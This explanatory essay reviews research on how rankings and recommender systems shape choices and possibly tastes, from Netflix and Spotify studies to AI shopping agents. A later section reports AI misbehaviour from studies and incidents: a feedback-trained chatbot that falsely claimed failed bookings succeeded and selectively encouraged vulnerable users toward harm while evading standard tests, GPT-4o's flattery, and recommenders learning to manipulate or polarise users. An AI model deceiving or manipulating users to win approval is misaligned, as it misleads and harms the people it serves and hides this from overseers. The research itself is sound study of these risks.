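Researchers who cannot rearrange a page can compare items that barely made or missed a cut-off, as Aguiar and Waldfogel did with songs just inside and just outside Spotify's Top 50. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Suppose a shop's software scores two suitcases at 0.701 and 0.700 and has room for only one on the first page. If placement had no effect, sales should rise smoothly with the score, so any jump at the cut-off measures the effect of placement. Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam applied the method to search advertisements in 2015.

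The method fails if sellers can see where the cut-off is and adjust their prices or bids to finish just above it, because those sellers may also differ in other ways. It also measures the effect only for near-ties, where position probably matters most. A shopper who finds two suitcases equally appealing has little reason to scroll past the first, but she may scroll a long way to find the one she came for. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that position mattered more in searches with more candidate results, perhaps because the top results in those searches were more alike.

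In *The Power of Rankings* (2018), Raluca Ursu used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some visitors hotels in random order. Hotels nearer the top got more clicks, but once people had clicked on a hotel, its position didn't affect whether they booked it. Position still affects sales, since few people book a hotel they haven't looked at. This evidence suggests that position affects which hotels people consider, but not how much they like them.

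### When people see the prediction

A service can also display its predicted rating, such as four and a half stars beside a film. People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested whether predicted ratings anchor what people say they like.

In two laboratory experiments, participants saw a predicted rating for a television programme and gave their own rating immediately after watching it. In the second, described in the team's slides *Understanding the implications of recommender systems*, each participant watched an unfamiliar show that a real recommender had predicted they would rate between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. Some saw the real prediction, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw none. People's ratings shifted towards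 the false predictions. A third experiment showed each person predictions with errors of different sizes, and larger errors caused proportionally larger shifts.

Two results suggest that people did not simply copy the predicted rating. In the first experiment, false predictions had no significant effect when participants had reason to think the system was unreliable. Compared with showing no prediction, a falsely low one lowered people's ratings, but a falsely high one did not raise them significantly. A service that inflates its predictions to make viewers happier might therefore gain little, though one experiment is weak evidence of a difference between high and low predictions.

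The same researchers then tested whether false predictions also change what people will pay. Their *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) reports three experiments with digital songs. According to the researchers' own account, reposted by Low (2018), the experiments had 169 participants in total, all college students. In the first experiment, students saw one to five stars beside some songs and believed that these were predictions based on their own tastes, but the researchers had assigned the stars at random. According to Carlson School of Management's *Shawn Curley*, each extra star raised the price students would pay by 10 to 15%. At that rate, a student who would pay 80 cents for a song with two stars would pay between about 97 cents and $1.06 if it had four.

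In the second experiment, adding errors to real recommendations had a similar effect. In the third, students had to listen to a sample of each song before naming a price, and the stars still influenced the prices they named. So the students were not just using the stars as a substitute for hearing the music. Someone can know how a song sounds and still have little idea whether it is worth 80 cents or a dollar, and a confident-looking prediction may help them decide.

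It is only partly clear whether this effect replicates. The song experiments repeated the basic result with a different product and outcome, but the same team ran them. The team also compared personal predictions with average user ratings in *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*, and tested displays that might weaken the bias in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019). Both papers extend the original work more than they check it. Better evidence would come from an independent laboratory repeating the 2013 design with more people and a preregistered plan. The effect could well be weaker when people shop at leisure.

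*The Economics of Recommender Systems* offers some support from outside the laboratory. It reports an experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, that randomly varied which films were recommended to each user and asked users what they expected of films they hadn't watched. Recommending a film increased viewing more than merely showing it, and also changed users' expectations, much as the best-seller sign did in the ice-cream shop. The laboratory ratings are harder to interpret because participants gave them after watching. The prediction may have made the programme more enjoyable, or it may have helped viewers who were undecided between three stars and four to choose a rating.

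### Recommendations for things people already wanted

A good recommender tends to suggest what a person would have chosen anyway, which makes its effect hard to measure. Suppose a shopper looking at a tent on Amazon clicks on a sleeping bag recommended beside it. If she would have searched for one a minute later, the recommendation only saved her a search. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2023) lists easier navigation as one possible benefit of recommendations, separate from showing people products of higher value to them.

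In 2015, Amit Sharma, Jake Hofman and Duncan Watts tried to estimate how many clicks on Amazon's recommendations would have happened anyway. In nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million users, they found more than 4,000 products that had a sudden jump in visits while direct visits to a product recommended beside them stayed flat. The flat direct visits suggest that general interest in the recommended product had not changed, so any extra clicks on it probably came from the recommendation.

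Suppose the tent's page normally gets 1,000 visits a day, and 100 of those visitors click through to the sleeping bag. Then a television programme features the tent, and visits rise to 5,000 and clicks to 200. The 4,000 extra visitors made 100 extra clicks, a rate of 2.5%. If the recommendation has the same effect on ordinary visitors, it causes only 25 of the usual 100 clicks, and the other 75 come from people who wanted a sleeping bag anyway.

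Sharma and colleagues estimated that at least 75% of recommendation clicks for the products they studied would probably have happened without the recommendations. The main weakness of this estimate is its assumption that the extra visitors during a surge of interest in a product respond to recommendations like the usual ones. People who look up a tent after seeing it on television may be less interested in camping equipment than people who visit on a normal day. In that case, recommendations cause more of regular shoppers' clicks than the estimate implies.

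### What Netflix's recommender adds

The same problem affects the best-known figure about Netflix, that 80% of viewing comes from its recommendations. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) applies this figure to the 97 billion hours that people watched in the first half of 2026, although the percentage dates from a 2015 paper. The figure describes where viewing starts, so a subscriber who opens Netflix to watch a drama her sister mentioned and finds it in the top row adds to the 80%, even though she would have searched for it if it hadn't been there.

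In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated how different recommendations would change what people watch. They fitted a statistical model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American subscribers, with roughly 7,000 titles available. In the model, each choice depends on the subscriber's interests, judged from past viewing, and on a boost for any title the homepage recommends. To separate the two effects, the researchers used cases where the recommender showed different titles to similar people, which happens partly because it deliberately experiments a little.

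The researchers checked the model against a randomised experiment in 2025. The experiment ran for five weeks with eight groups of about a million subscribers each. In each group, Netflix made one category, such as films or unscripted shows, more prominent and some other titles less prominent. The researchers then measured how many viewers of the less prominent titles switched to each of the other titles and how many watched nothing. The model's predictions of these switches correlated at 0.86 with what people did.

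According to the model, replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would reduce the chance that a subscriber watches something on a given day by 16%. Showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12%, and going back to the kind of algorithm Netflix used around 2015 would reduce it by 4%. These effects are large for the company but far below 80%. They don't measure the effect of removing recommendations altogether, since even a random homepage gives people something to click. But they suggest that most viewing that starts on the homepage would continue in some form if the recommendations were much worse.

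The model also shows why a recommended title does so well. The figures below give the chance that a subscriber watches a particular title. They are invented but roughly match the paper's averages.

| | Not recommended | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average subscriber | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Subscribers the recommender picks for it | 1.6% | 3.0% |

People who are recommended a title are 2.9 percentage points more likely to watch it than an average subscriber who isn't. Of that gap, 1.5 points (51.3%) would exist without the recommendation because these people were already keener on the title, which Zielnicki and colleagues call selection. The recommendation accounts for the rest. The effect of recommending the title to anybody is 0.2 points (6.8%), and the remaining 1.2 points (41.9%) arise because the people the recommender picks respond more strongly.

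The last share deserves some caution because the model assumes that a recommendation boosts a title's appeal equally for every subscriber. In the model, an equal boost adds more percentage points to a 1% chance of watching than to a 0.1% chance, so the stronger response of well-chosen viewers is partly built in. The 16% is also an extrapolation, because no group in the experiment had a fully random homepage. The researchers think the true loss would be larger, since subscribers would stop trusting bad recommendations. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company and the sixth had been a paid contractor, so an independent estimate would be useful.

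### Fewer hits, more moderately popular titles

Aridor and colleagues directly measured the effect of improvements to Netflix's recommender in a holdback test. For 60 days between February and April 2025, Netflix kept some subscribers on the algorithms in place at the start and gave others each update as engineers released it. The experiment included 8,559,252 subscribers. All six authors worked for Netflix during the project.

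The updates moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards the next 45%. The less popular half of the catalogue barely gained. Viewing moved in the same direction but by less. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of all the titles' shares, which gives a high figure when a few titles account for most of the total. This measure fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for viewing. Viewing probably changed less because subscribers also search for titles, return to series they have started and ignore suggestions.

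Aridor and colleagues explain the shift by the amount of data each title generates. When the software can't predict whether a subscriber would like a lesser-known drama, it tends to recommend a hit instead. A better algorithm can use the same number of plays to identify who would like the drama. It adds little for a hit that already reaches the right people, or for an obscure title that hardly anyone has watched. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it separately because it bundled the updates together.

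Total viewing hours rose by only 0.37%, or about 13 seconds a day for someone who watches an hour a day. Applied to the 97 billion hours watched in early 2026, the same percentage would be about 360 million hours. Subscribers also played 1.2% more distinct titles.

It is less clear how much viewers enjoyed the extra titles. They watched more titles for at least half an hour and gave more thumbs-up ratings, but both fell slightly as a share of all the titles they started. The updates may have led viewers to try titles they were less keen on, in addition to what they would have watched anyway.

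As with Spotify's podcasts, personal recommendations seem to spread the audience across more titles than a list of hits would. In Zielnicki and colleagues' model, a homepage of the most popular titles would make viewing 42.5% more concentrated than it is now. The holdback test compares a newer recommender with a slightly older one, so it can't show how varied viewing would be without any recommender, or what happens when a system learns from its own recommendations for many years.

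### When an assistant picks one product

Shoppers can now ask an AI assistant to choose a product for them instead of looking through a page of options. In September 2025 OpenAI announced a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how such assistants choose by building a mock online shop and having three AI models each pick one product from a grid of eight. They gave the models no special requirements and asked for something that would suit a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, number of reviews and labels.

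Position affected the models as well as people. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the two on the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and they still favoured items near the top when given a plain text list instead of a page.

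Labels also affected which products the AI shoppers chose. When a product with a 10% chance of selection gained an "Overall Pick" label, its chance rose to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8 or 9%. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the labels contained no information about quality. If a real shop gave the "Overall Pick" label to products it expected to sell well, AI shoppers would help make that prediction come true.

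The models generally chose cheaper and better-rated products, but they sometimes missed small advantages. When products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude picked a lower-rated one almost 29% of the time. Sellers could also exploit how the models choose. When the researchers had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, the change had no significant effect in three-quarters of cases, but one phone case gained almost 24 percentage points.

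The models also bought different products. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two chose it about 25% of the time. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, and its choice of products changed considerably. A model update could therefore suddenly gain or lose a seller customers, even if shoppers' preferences stayed the same. All three models date from 2025, and their successors may make fewer mistakes or choose differently.

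The experiment measured what models choose but not whether people accept those choices, on which there is less evidence. Tobias Werner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a conversational AI model could steer which products people chose in a behavioural experiment. But how often shoppers follow an assistant probably depends on the product. Someone may accept any toothpaste it suggests but carefully check its choice of washing machine.

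An assistant that gives a single answer has more influence than a ranking, if people follow the answer. On Google, the usual first result kept 24% of clicks after moving to second place. A product that comes second in an assistant's comparison gets no sale unless the shopper, who may not know there was a close second, asks for alternatives.

Purchases can also become more alike when an assistant recommends only one product. Suppose that, after comparing two watches, 60 out of 100 shoppers would prefer A and 40 would prefer B. If they all saw both, many of the 40 would choose B even if A came first. An assistant that has no information about them and picks the best watch for a typical person will choose A every time. Shoppers can prevent this by describing what they want. Allouah and colleagues found that asking for a low price made the models more sensitive to price, although position still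 affected their choices. But shoppers have to know what to ask for, and people often discover what they want in a watch by looking at several.

If the assistant also places the order, a sale shows only that the assistant picked the product, no longer that the shopper preferred it to anything else. The seller would have to use returns, complaints and what she asks for next time to learn whether she liked it.

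## How recommenders learn from behaviour they caused

A streaming service retrains its recommender on listening records that earlier recommendations helped to produce, so it can easily mistake the effect of those recommendations for listeners' taste. This can happen even if nobody designed the system to influence anyone.

### Two songs and one slot

Suppose a music service has two new songs, A and B, and 30% of listeners would play either one if it appeared on their screen. The service can show each listener only one song, so it picks the one with more plays so far, or picks at random if they are tied. If the first song anyone plays is A, it takes the lead and the service shows it to everyone from then on. After another 1,000 listeners, A has about 300 plays and B has none.

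The records now seem to show that the service was right to promote A. Testing a rival model on the same records wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a model that ranked B first would appear wrong about every listener. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) warned in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* that data collected under one recommender favour other recommenders that resemble it.

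A service that ranks songs by the share of listeners who play them, instead of by total plays, can still end up recommending the worse song. Suppose it first shows each song to ten people, and B is the better song, with a true play rate of 35% against A's 30%. B has about a one in four chance of getting two plays or fewer. If B gets two and A gets four, the service estimates their rates at 20% and 40% and shows only A. As more people see A, its estimated rate falls towards 30%, but it will probably never drop below 20%, so B isn't shown again. Continuing to show a song tends to correct an overestimate of its play rate, but an underestimate can last forever because the service stops showing the song.

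The usual remedy is random exploration, or occasionally showing people something other than the top-ranked item. If the service shows B to a random tenth of the next 1,000 listeners, B will have about 37 plays from 110 showings, or 34%. A will have about 274 from 910, or 30%, so B will probably take the lead. But exploration also shows some listeners a worse song. If only 10% of people would play B, the service would lose about 20 plays over those 100 showings.

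### Simulated audiences that grew more alike

Chaney and colleagues simulated a recommender repeating this loop many times for a community of 100 users. Each user had fixed preferences and chose one item at a time, based on its position in her list and how much she expected to like it. New items kept arriving. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and with an ideal one that had access to everyone's preferences.

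The researchers measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two people choose 50 items each and have 20 in common, the figure is 20/80, or 0.25. People with the same tastes should choose some of the same things, so the researchers looked for similarity beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

When each recommender was trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar, but this excess similarity then faded. When the recommenders were retrained after every round, it kept growing under all four common recommenders, without a matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. The users who lost most, compared with the ideal recommender, tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's. Someone with unusual tastes may therefore do badly under a system that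 works well on average.

Users' preferences were fixed in this simulation, so the recommenders made their choices more alike but not their tastes. The size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions, such as how much an item's position matters. A user picks the tenth item over the first only if she expects to like it more than six times as much, although the researchers report that their results held for other settings. By contrast, updates to Netflix's real recommender made viewing slightly less concentrated, but that test didn't include an ideal recommender for comparison.

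Chaney and colleagues also made a preliminary test of reweighting the data, so that a choice counts for more if the system was unlikely to show that item. Reweighting made users better off and their choices less alike. To use the method, a company has to record how likely each item was to appear, which is much easier if it shows some items at random.

### When each recommendation strengthens a taste

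In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues added the possibility that recommendations change what people like. They studied matrix factorisation, a standard method that describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers. The method multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results to get a score, s. The predicted chance that the user will like the item is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of zero means 50%.

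The main assumption is that users' tastes drift in the direction the system predicts. If the system predicts that someone will probably enjoy an item, her actual chance of liking it is a little higher than predicted. If it predicts that she probably won't, her actual chance is a little lower. With a mild drift, a listener predicted to have a 60% chance of liking a jazz track will actually have about a 66% chance. Once the system learns this and raises its estimate to 66%, her actual chance is about 73%.

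The researchers proved that under this assumption the system and the user never stop changing. They would stop only if every score were zero, meaning that the system predicted a 50% chance of the user liking each item, and even a tiny departure from zero grows. The result requires some drift and a varied enough catalogue, but holds at any learning speed. In simulations that started from real film and song ratings, the chance of liking an item moved towards either 0% or 100%.

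The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that a user's actual taste is always the system's prediction plus a small push in the same direction, so she has no independent taste to return to. If the system wrongly gave a jazz lover a 40% chance of liking jazz, her actual chance in the model would be about 34%. The theorem shows what would happen if people's tastes drifted like this, but it doesn't establish whether they do.

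Kalimeris and colleagues also describe a three-week experiment on Facebook, where three of the four authors worked. More than a quarter of the videos recommended to each participant had probably contained borderline nudity. For about 37,000 participants, Facebook cut these videos' scores to a tenth of their usual value, while a similar group kept the ordinary recommendations. The first group saw fewer such videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests that the recommender had been showing them more of this material than they wanted, since seeing less of it should have reduced their activity if they had fully come to prefer it.

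### The sleep reminder that kept people up

The best evidence from a real recommender comes from a campaign that had the opposite of its intended effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week in April and May 2022, the platform promoted videos in which 28 celebrities urged viewers to go to bed.

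The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the scores of the reminder videos for these users until each had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 users in the campaign with 100,000 others. About 18% of the campaign group and 2% of the comparison group received a reminder.

During the campaign, the first group spent almost 15% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the comparison group, and about 2% more time overall. After the platform stopped boosting the videos, night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week, and total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks.

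Luo and colleagues' explanation resembles the story of songs A and B. The platform had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, so it had little evidence of their interest. The campaign forced it to show them more of these videos. When they responded, the recommender learned from it and kept showing them related material after the campaign ended.

Changes in the recommendations support this. In the eight weeks after the campaign, gaming videos made up about 4.1% of recommendations in the campaign group instead of about 3.9%, a relative increase of 3.9%. The share for celebrity entertainment rose by a relative 0.6%, while the share for videos about books fell by 2.4%. The types of video that celebrity fans had often seen before the experiment gained most. The campaign's change to the recommender did not cover live broadcasts, and time spent on them stayed the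 same, so people had not simply become more attached to the app.

However, the researchers inferred, rather than observed, that the recommender had updated its estimate of these users' interests. The platform's scores also depend on the time of day, so people who had formed a habit of staying up later might have seen more gaming videos even if the recommender had learned nothing new about their interests. The estimated effect is also surprisingly large. It implies that a single reminder, among the roughly 400 videos a typical user receives each day, nearly doubled night-time use among the people who received one because of the campaign.

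Luo and colleagues expected users who already saw a moderate amount of celebrity content to be affected most, because the system had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences are too small to rule out chance. A better test would randomly exclude some users' responses to the campaign from the training data. If those users' recommendations and viewing returned to normal sooner than other users', the system's learning would be the likely cause of the difference.

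Luo and colleagues think the system discovered demand that already existed. Some of their evidence would also fit a change in taste, because people became more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every type. The researchers attribute this increase to better choices of individual videos.

### When changing the viewer pays

None of these systems needed a reason to change anybody. A system rewarded for long-term engagement could have one.

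Suppose a service recommends one video to a viewer today and another tomorrow. She is particular about cookery videos and clicks on half of those it recommends. She clicks on only 30% of football clips. But if she sees a recommended football clip today, she will start to follow a team, and tomorrow she will click on 80% of football clips because almost any clip about her team will interest her.

| Today's video | Tomorrow's video | Expected clicks today | Expected clicks tomorrow | Total |
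|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | Cookery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cookery | Football | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Football | Cookery | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Football | Football | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A system rewarded only for the next click recommends cookery on both days, because cookery brings in 0.5 clicks today and football only 0.3. A system rewarded for total clicks recommends football on both days, because losing 0.2 clicks today gains it 0.3 tomorrow. Over 30 days, football would bring in 23.5 clicks and cookery 15.

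Engineers can train a system to make such trade-offs with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. They usually give later rewards less weight. If a click tomorrow is worth a fraction g of a click today, football brings more reward over the two days when 0.3 + 0.8g is greater than 0.5 + 0.5g, or when g is above two-thirds.

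A system rewarded for the next click might also turn someone into a football fan, but only as a side effect, because its training gives it no credit for clicks she makes later as a result. The long-term system is rewarded for those later clicks, so its training can reinforce recommendations that change her taste. This differs from the steering described earlier, which makes people easier to predict. Here the reward is for clicks, so the system would favour a less predictable taste if it led to more of them.

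### How a short-sighted system can act as if it planned ahead

Even if a system is rewarded only for the next click, the way engineers choose between systems can bring this incentive back, as *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in an algorithm's incoming data that the algorithm itself caused.

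In one of their tests, a program played a simple game, choosing each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in that round but raises it by one point in the next. A program that learns only from its immediate reward should always defect, and with ordinary training the programs almost always did. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With this method, called population-based training, the programs often cooperated. A program that always cooperates scores 0 each round and one that always defects scores −0.5, so the selection favoured cooperators even though each program's own training used only immediate reward.

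Engineers make the same kind of selection when they test several versions of a recommender on live users and keep the best. A version that happens to turn users into football fans could win a month-long test, even if its training rewarded only the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The researchers stress that they programmed the simulated users to change in response to what they saw, so the experiment tests only whether the training method increases these changes. When recommenders with the same accuracy were compared, the method increased the changes only among those that were right more than 60% of the time.

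They tried to remove the incentive by moving each program to a different copy of the environment every round, so that any change it caused would benefit another program instead. This worked well in the simple tests but poorly in the news simulation.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) proposes a definition of when a system exploits its influence over people. A system exploits "user tampering" if it would ever recommend something different had it been trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on what people like. The long-term system in the football example meets this definition, because it would recommend cookery if football clips could not create fans.

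Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea with a simulated recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing among left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sources. In the simulation, showing a user an article from the opposing side made her more likely to click on articles from her own side later, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on research into polarisation on social media, but describe their version as greatly simplified.

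With a left-wing user, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what she liked. It then showed her mostly right-wing articles, which she seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed her mostly left-wing articles, which she now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it could not usefully influence, it recommended what they liked.

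The system gained little by doing this. A crude alternative, which recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a safer one was nearly as good. But the alternative probably polarised users a little too, because its random phase included some articles from the opposing side. The result doesn't show how much a company would gain from influencing real people.

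### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

A chatbot can influence people more directly than a ranked list can, because it writes its replies instead of only ranking existing content. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small language model that its developers had already trained to be safe and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

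In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use or theft and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, which it learned to do.

Real users vary, so the researchers repeated the second test with a population in which only 2% rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and gave harmful encouragement only to them and sensible advice to everyone else. The descriptions hinted that the 2% were gullible, but the researchers found that the result didn't depend on this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no change in this model.

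Adding conventional safety data to the training did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations stopped the false booking confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

Most of this was a response to immediate ratings, and it changed what users believed or did more than what they liked. In the setting closest to the football example, the chatbot influenced a choice that affected its rating later in the conversation. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the researchers arranged for those who tried it to enjoy it and give higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. Training over as many as ten exchanges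 was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harmful behaviour.

A milder version of the problem reached real users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company said, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that its changes had weakened its main reward signal. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI released it because it had done well in trials with users.

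In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But it would also reward a chatbot for changing what people want in ways that make them easier to satisfy.

Other companies have also used reactions from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training models to earn "love" reactions from people using Meta's chatbot. Users give these reactions to about one message in a thousand. The training also rewarded helpfulness and safety, which limits how far a model can go to earn them.

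*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving a chatbot in public use, says the developers concluded that training directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings was unsafe, even though the predictions agreed well with their main measure of quality. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model could learn to flatter. They seldom gave one to a clarifying question, so a model could learn to write a long answer when it should have asked what they meant. The developers now use these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

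### How much simulations can prove

In all the simulations of recommenders that change tastes, the researchers decided how users would respond. The results therefore show that some training methods will exploit people's susceptibility if it exists, but not how susceptible people are. The football example also relies on an assumed response. Over two days, showing football gets more clicks than showing cookery only if it raises the viewer's click rate above 70%. If it could raise the rate only from 30% to 40%, the system would get more clicks by always showing cookery.

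Over a longer horizon, a smaller change in the viewer's taste becomes worthwhile. Over 30 days, her click rate for football would only have to reach 51%. But the system would have to discover this from noisy records, because her clicks also depend on her mood, her free time and everything else she has seen. Williams and colleagues ran into unstable training, which suggests that this is hard, though better methods could make it easier. A company can avoid this problem by running a large, long test and picking the winner, because it only has to compare total viewing.

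The objection doesn't apply to the GPT-4o episode or the Chinese campaign, because both involved real people. The GPT-4o episode shows that rewarding a system for users' approval can change its behaviour in ways its developers did not intend, and the Chinese campaign shows that a brief change in recommendations can have effects that last for weeks. But in neither case did researchers measure whether a system had changed people's tastes because it was rewarded for doing so.

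### What companies have disclosed

Platforms publish little about what they train their recommenders to maximise. The platform in Luo and colleagues' experiment scores each video by predicting how long a user will watch it and whether they will like or share it, and weighting these predictions according to its business goals. This objective is mainly short-term, although the company could choose the weights for their long-term effects.

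Kasirzadeh and Evans cite two papers from Facebook as evidence that large platforms have adopted reinforcement learning. The 2018 paper presents a general system called Horizon, and the 2020 paper is about how often to deliver a product to users. The papers show that Facebook developed the method, but not that the company used it to rank its main feed.

In 2019 Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that Minmin Chen, a Google researcher, had told a conference that adding reinforcement learning to YouTube's recommender had raised views by nearly 1%. Chen also said the system could lead users towards a different state instead of recommending familiar content. YouTube confirmed that it used the method, but said the aim was to make recommendations more accurate by reducing a bias towards popular videos. Both accounts may be true, since a system that explores more can correct old mistakes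 and also introduce people to new interests.

*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), by Lucas Maystre, Daniel Russo and Yu Zhao, describes a Spotify podcast recommender that aimed to increase listening over months and did so in randomised tests. The paper presents this as a departure from the common industry practice of optimising short-term measures. Such a system could succeed without changing anyone's taste, by recommending series that people keep returning to over ones they try once.

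## Whether recommendations change tastes or only choices

Suppose a streaming service puts a Malian guitarist at the top of a rock fan's screen every day for a month, and by the end she listens to him daily. At least five explanations fit her listening record.

| Explanation | What has changed | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | She notices him because he is at the top of the screen | She stops playing him once he moves down the screen |
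| Information | She knows that he exists and roughly how much she enjoys him | People who hear about him from a friend and try a few songs go on to play him just as much |
| Conformity | She wants to like what other people like | She plays him less when nobody can see what she plays |
| Habit | He has become her easiest option | She drops him when a new app makes her choose afresh |
| Changed taste | She enjoys him more than she used to, compared with other music she knows well | Long after the recommendations stop, she still picks him in private over music she knows equally well |

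Several of these can be true at once. She may learn something from a play count, as she would from the best-seller sign in the ice-cream shop, or it may make her want to fit in. If her choices were hidden from other people, she would have no reason to fit in, but she could still learn from the count. Music Lab's visitors chose songs alone at a computer, so wanting to fit in probably had little to do with how the download counts affected them.

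Information is the hardest to separate from taste, because a listener can't know how much she enjoys a musician until she has heard him. If she would have loved him at first hearing a year ago, she has learned something about him and about herself from the recommendation, but her taste is the same. If he bored her for two weeks and then she came to like him, her taste has probably changed. Her play counts could be identical in both cases, but ratings after the first and the twentieth hearing might tell them apart.

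### The persistence test

The best sign that a taste has changed is an effect that lasts after the recommendation stops, among people who know the alternatives. To test for this, a service could first play two musicians, A and B, to all participants until they knew both. It would recommend A to a random half and B to the other half for three months, then stop. Some months later, it would offer everyone both musicians with equal prominence and no ratings or play counts.

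If 60% of the first group then chose A and only 45% of the second group did, attention, conformity and ignorance of the other musician could hardly explain the gap, but habit still might. The researchers could check by asking people to choose between new songs by A and B, which nobody is used to playing yet.

The lasting effects described earlier don't meet this standard. The songs that still got extra streams after leaving a Spotify playlist may have been new to many listeners, and the platform behind the Chinese bedtime campaign probably kept recommending related videos.

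### Fixed tastes and growing skill

Some economists would not accept even a perfect result as evidence that a taste has changed. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes stay much the same over time and differ little between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On their view, people's behaviour changes because prices, incomes, knowledge and skills change.

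Music is one of Stigler and Becker's main examples. They suggest that a listener wants "music appreciation", which she produces from her time and her skill as a listener. Her skill depends on her education and on how much music she has appreciated before. They call this skill "consumption capital" because listening now is partly an investment that makes later listening more rewarding.

Suppose the rock fan values an hour of her time at £12. At first, an hour of listening to the guitarist gives her one unit of appreciation, so a unit costs her £12. A year later, an hour gives her three units, so a unit costs her £4. She consumes more appreciation because its price has fallen, and her underlying wants haven't changed.

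But she may not spend more hours listening. Each unit of appreciation now takes her 20 minutes instead of an hour. If this leads her to want nine units a week instead of two, she will listen for three hours instead of two. If she wants only four, she will listen for an hour and twenty minutes, even though she gets twice as much appreciation as before. The streaming service records how long she listens but not how much she appreciates the music.

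Under the theory, people can also consume more of something while getting less from it. In Stigler and Becker's account, heroin reduces a user's future capacity for euphoria. A user who wants euphoria almost regardless of how much heroin it takes will use more over time and feel less euphoria. If some video feeds work similarly, viewing time could rise while enjoyment falls.

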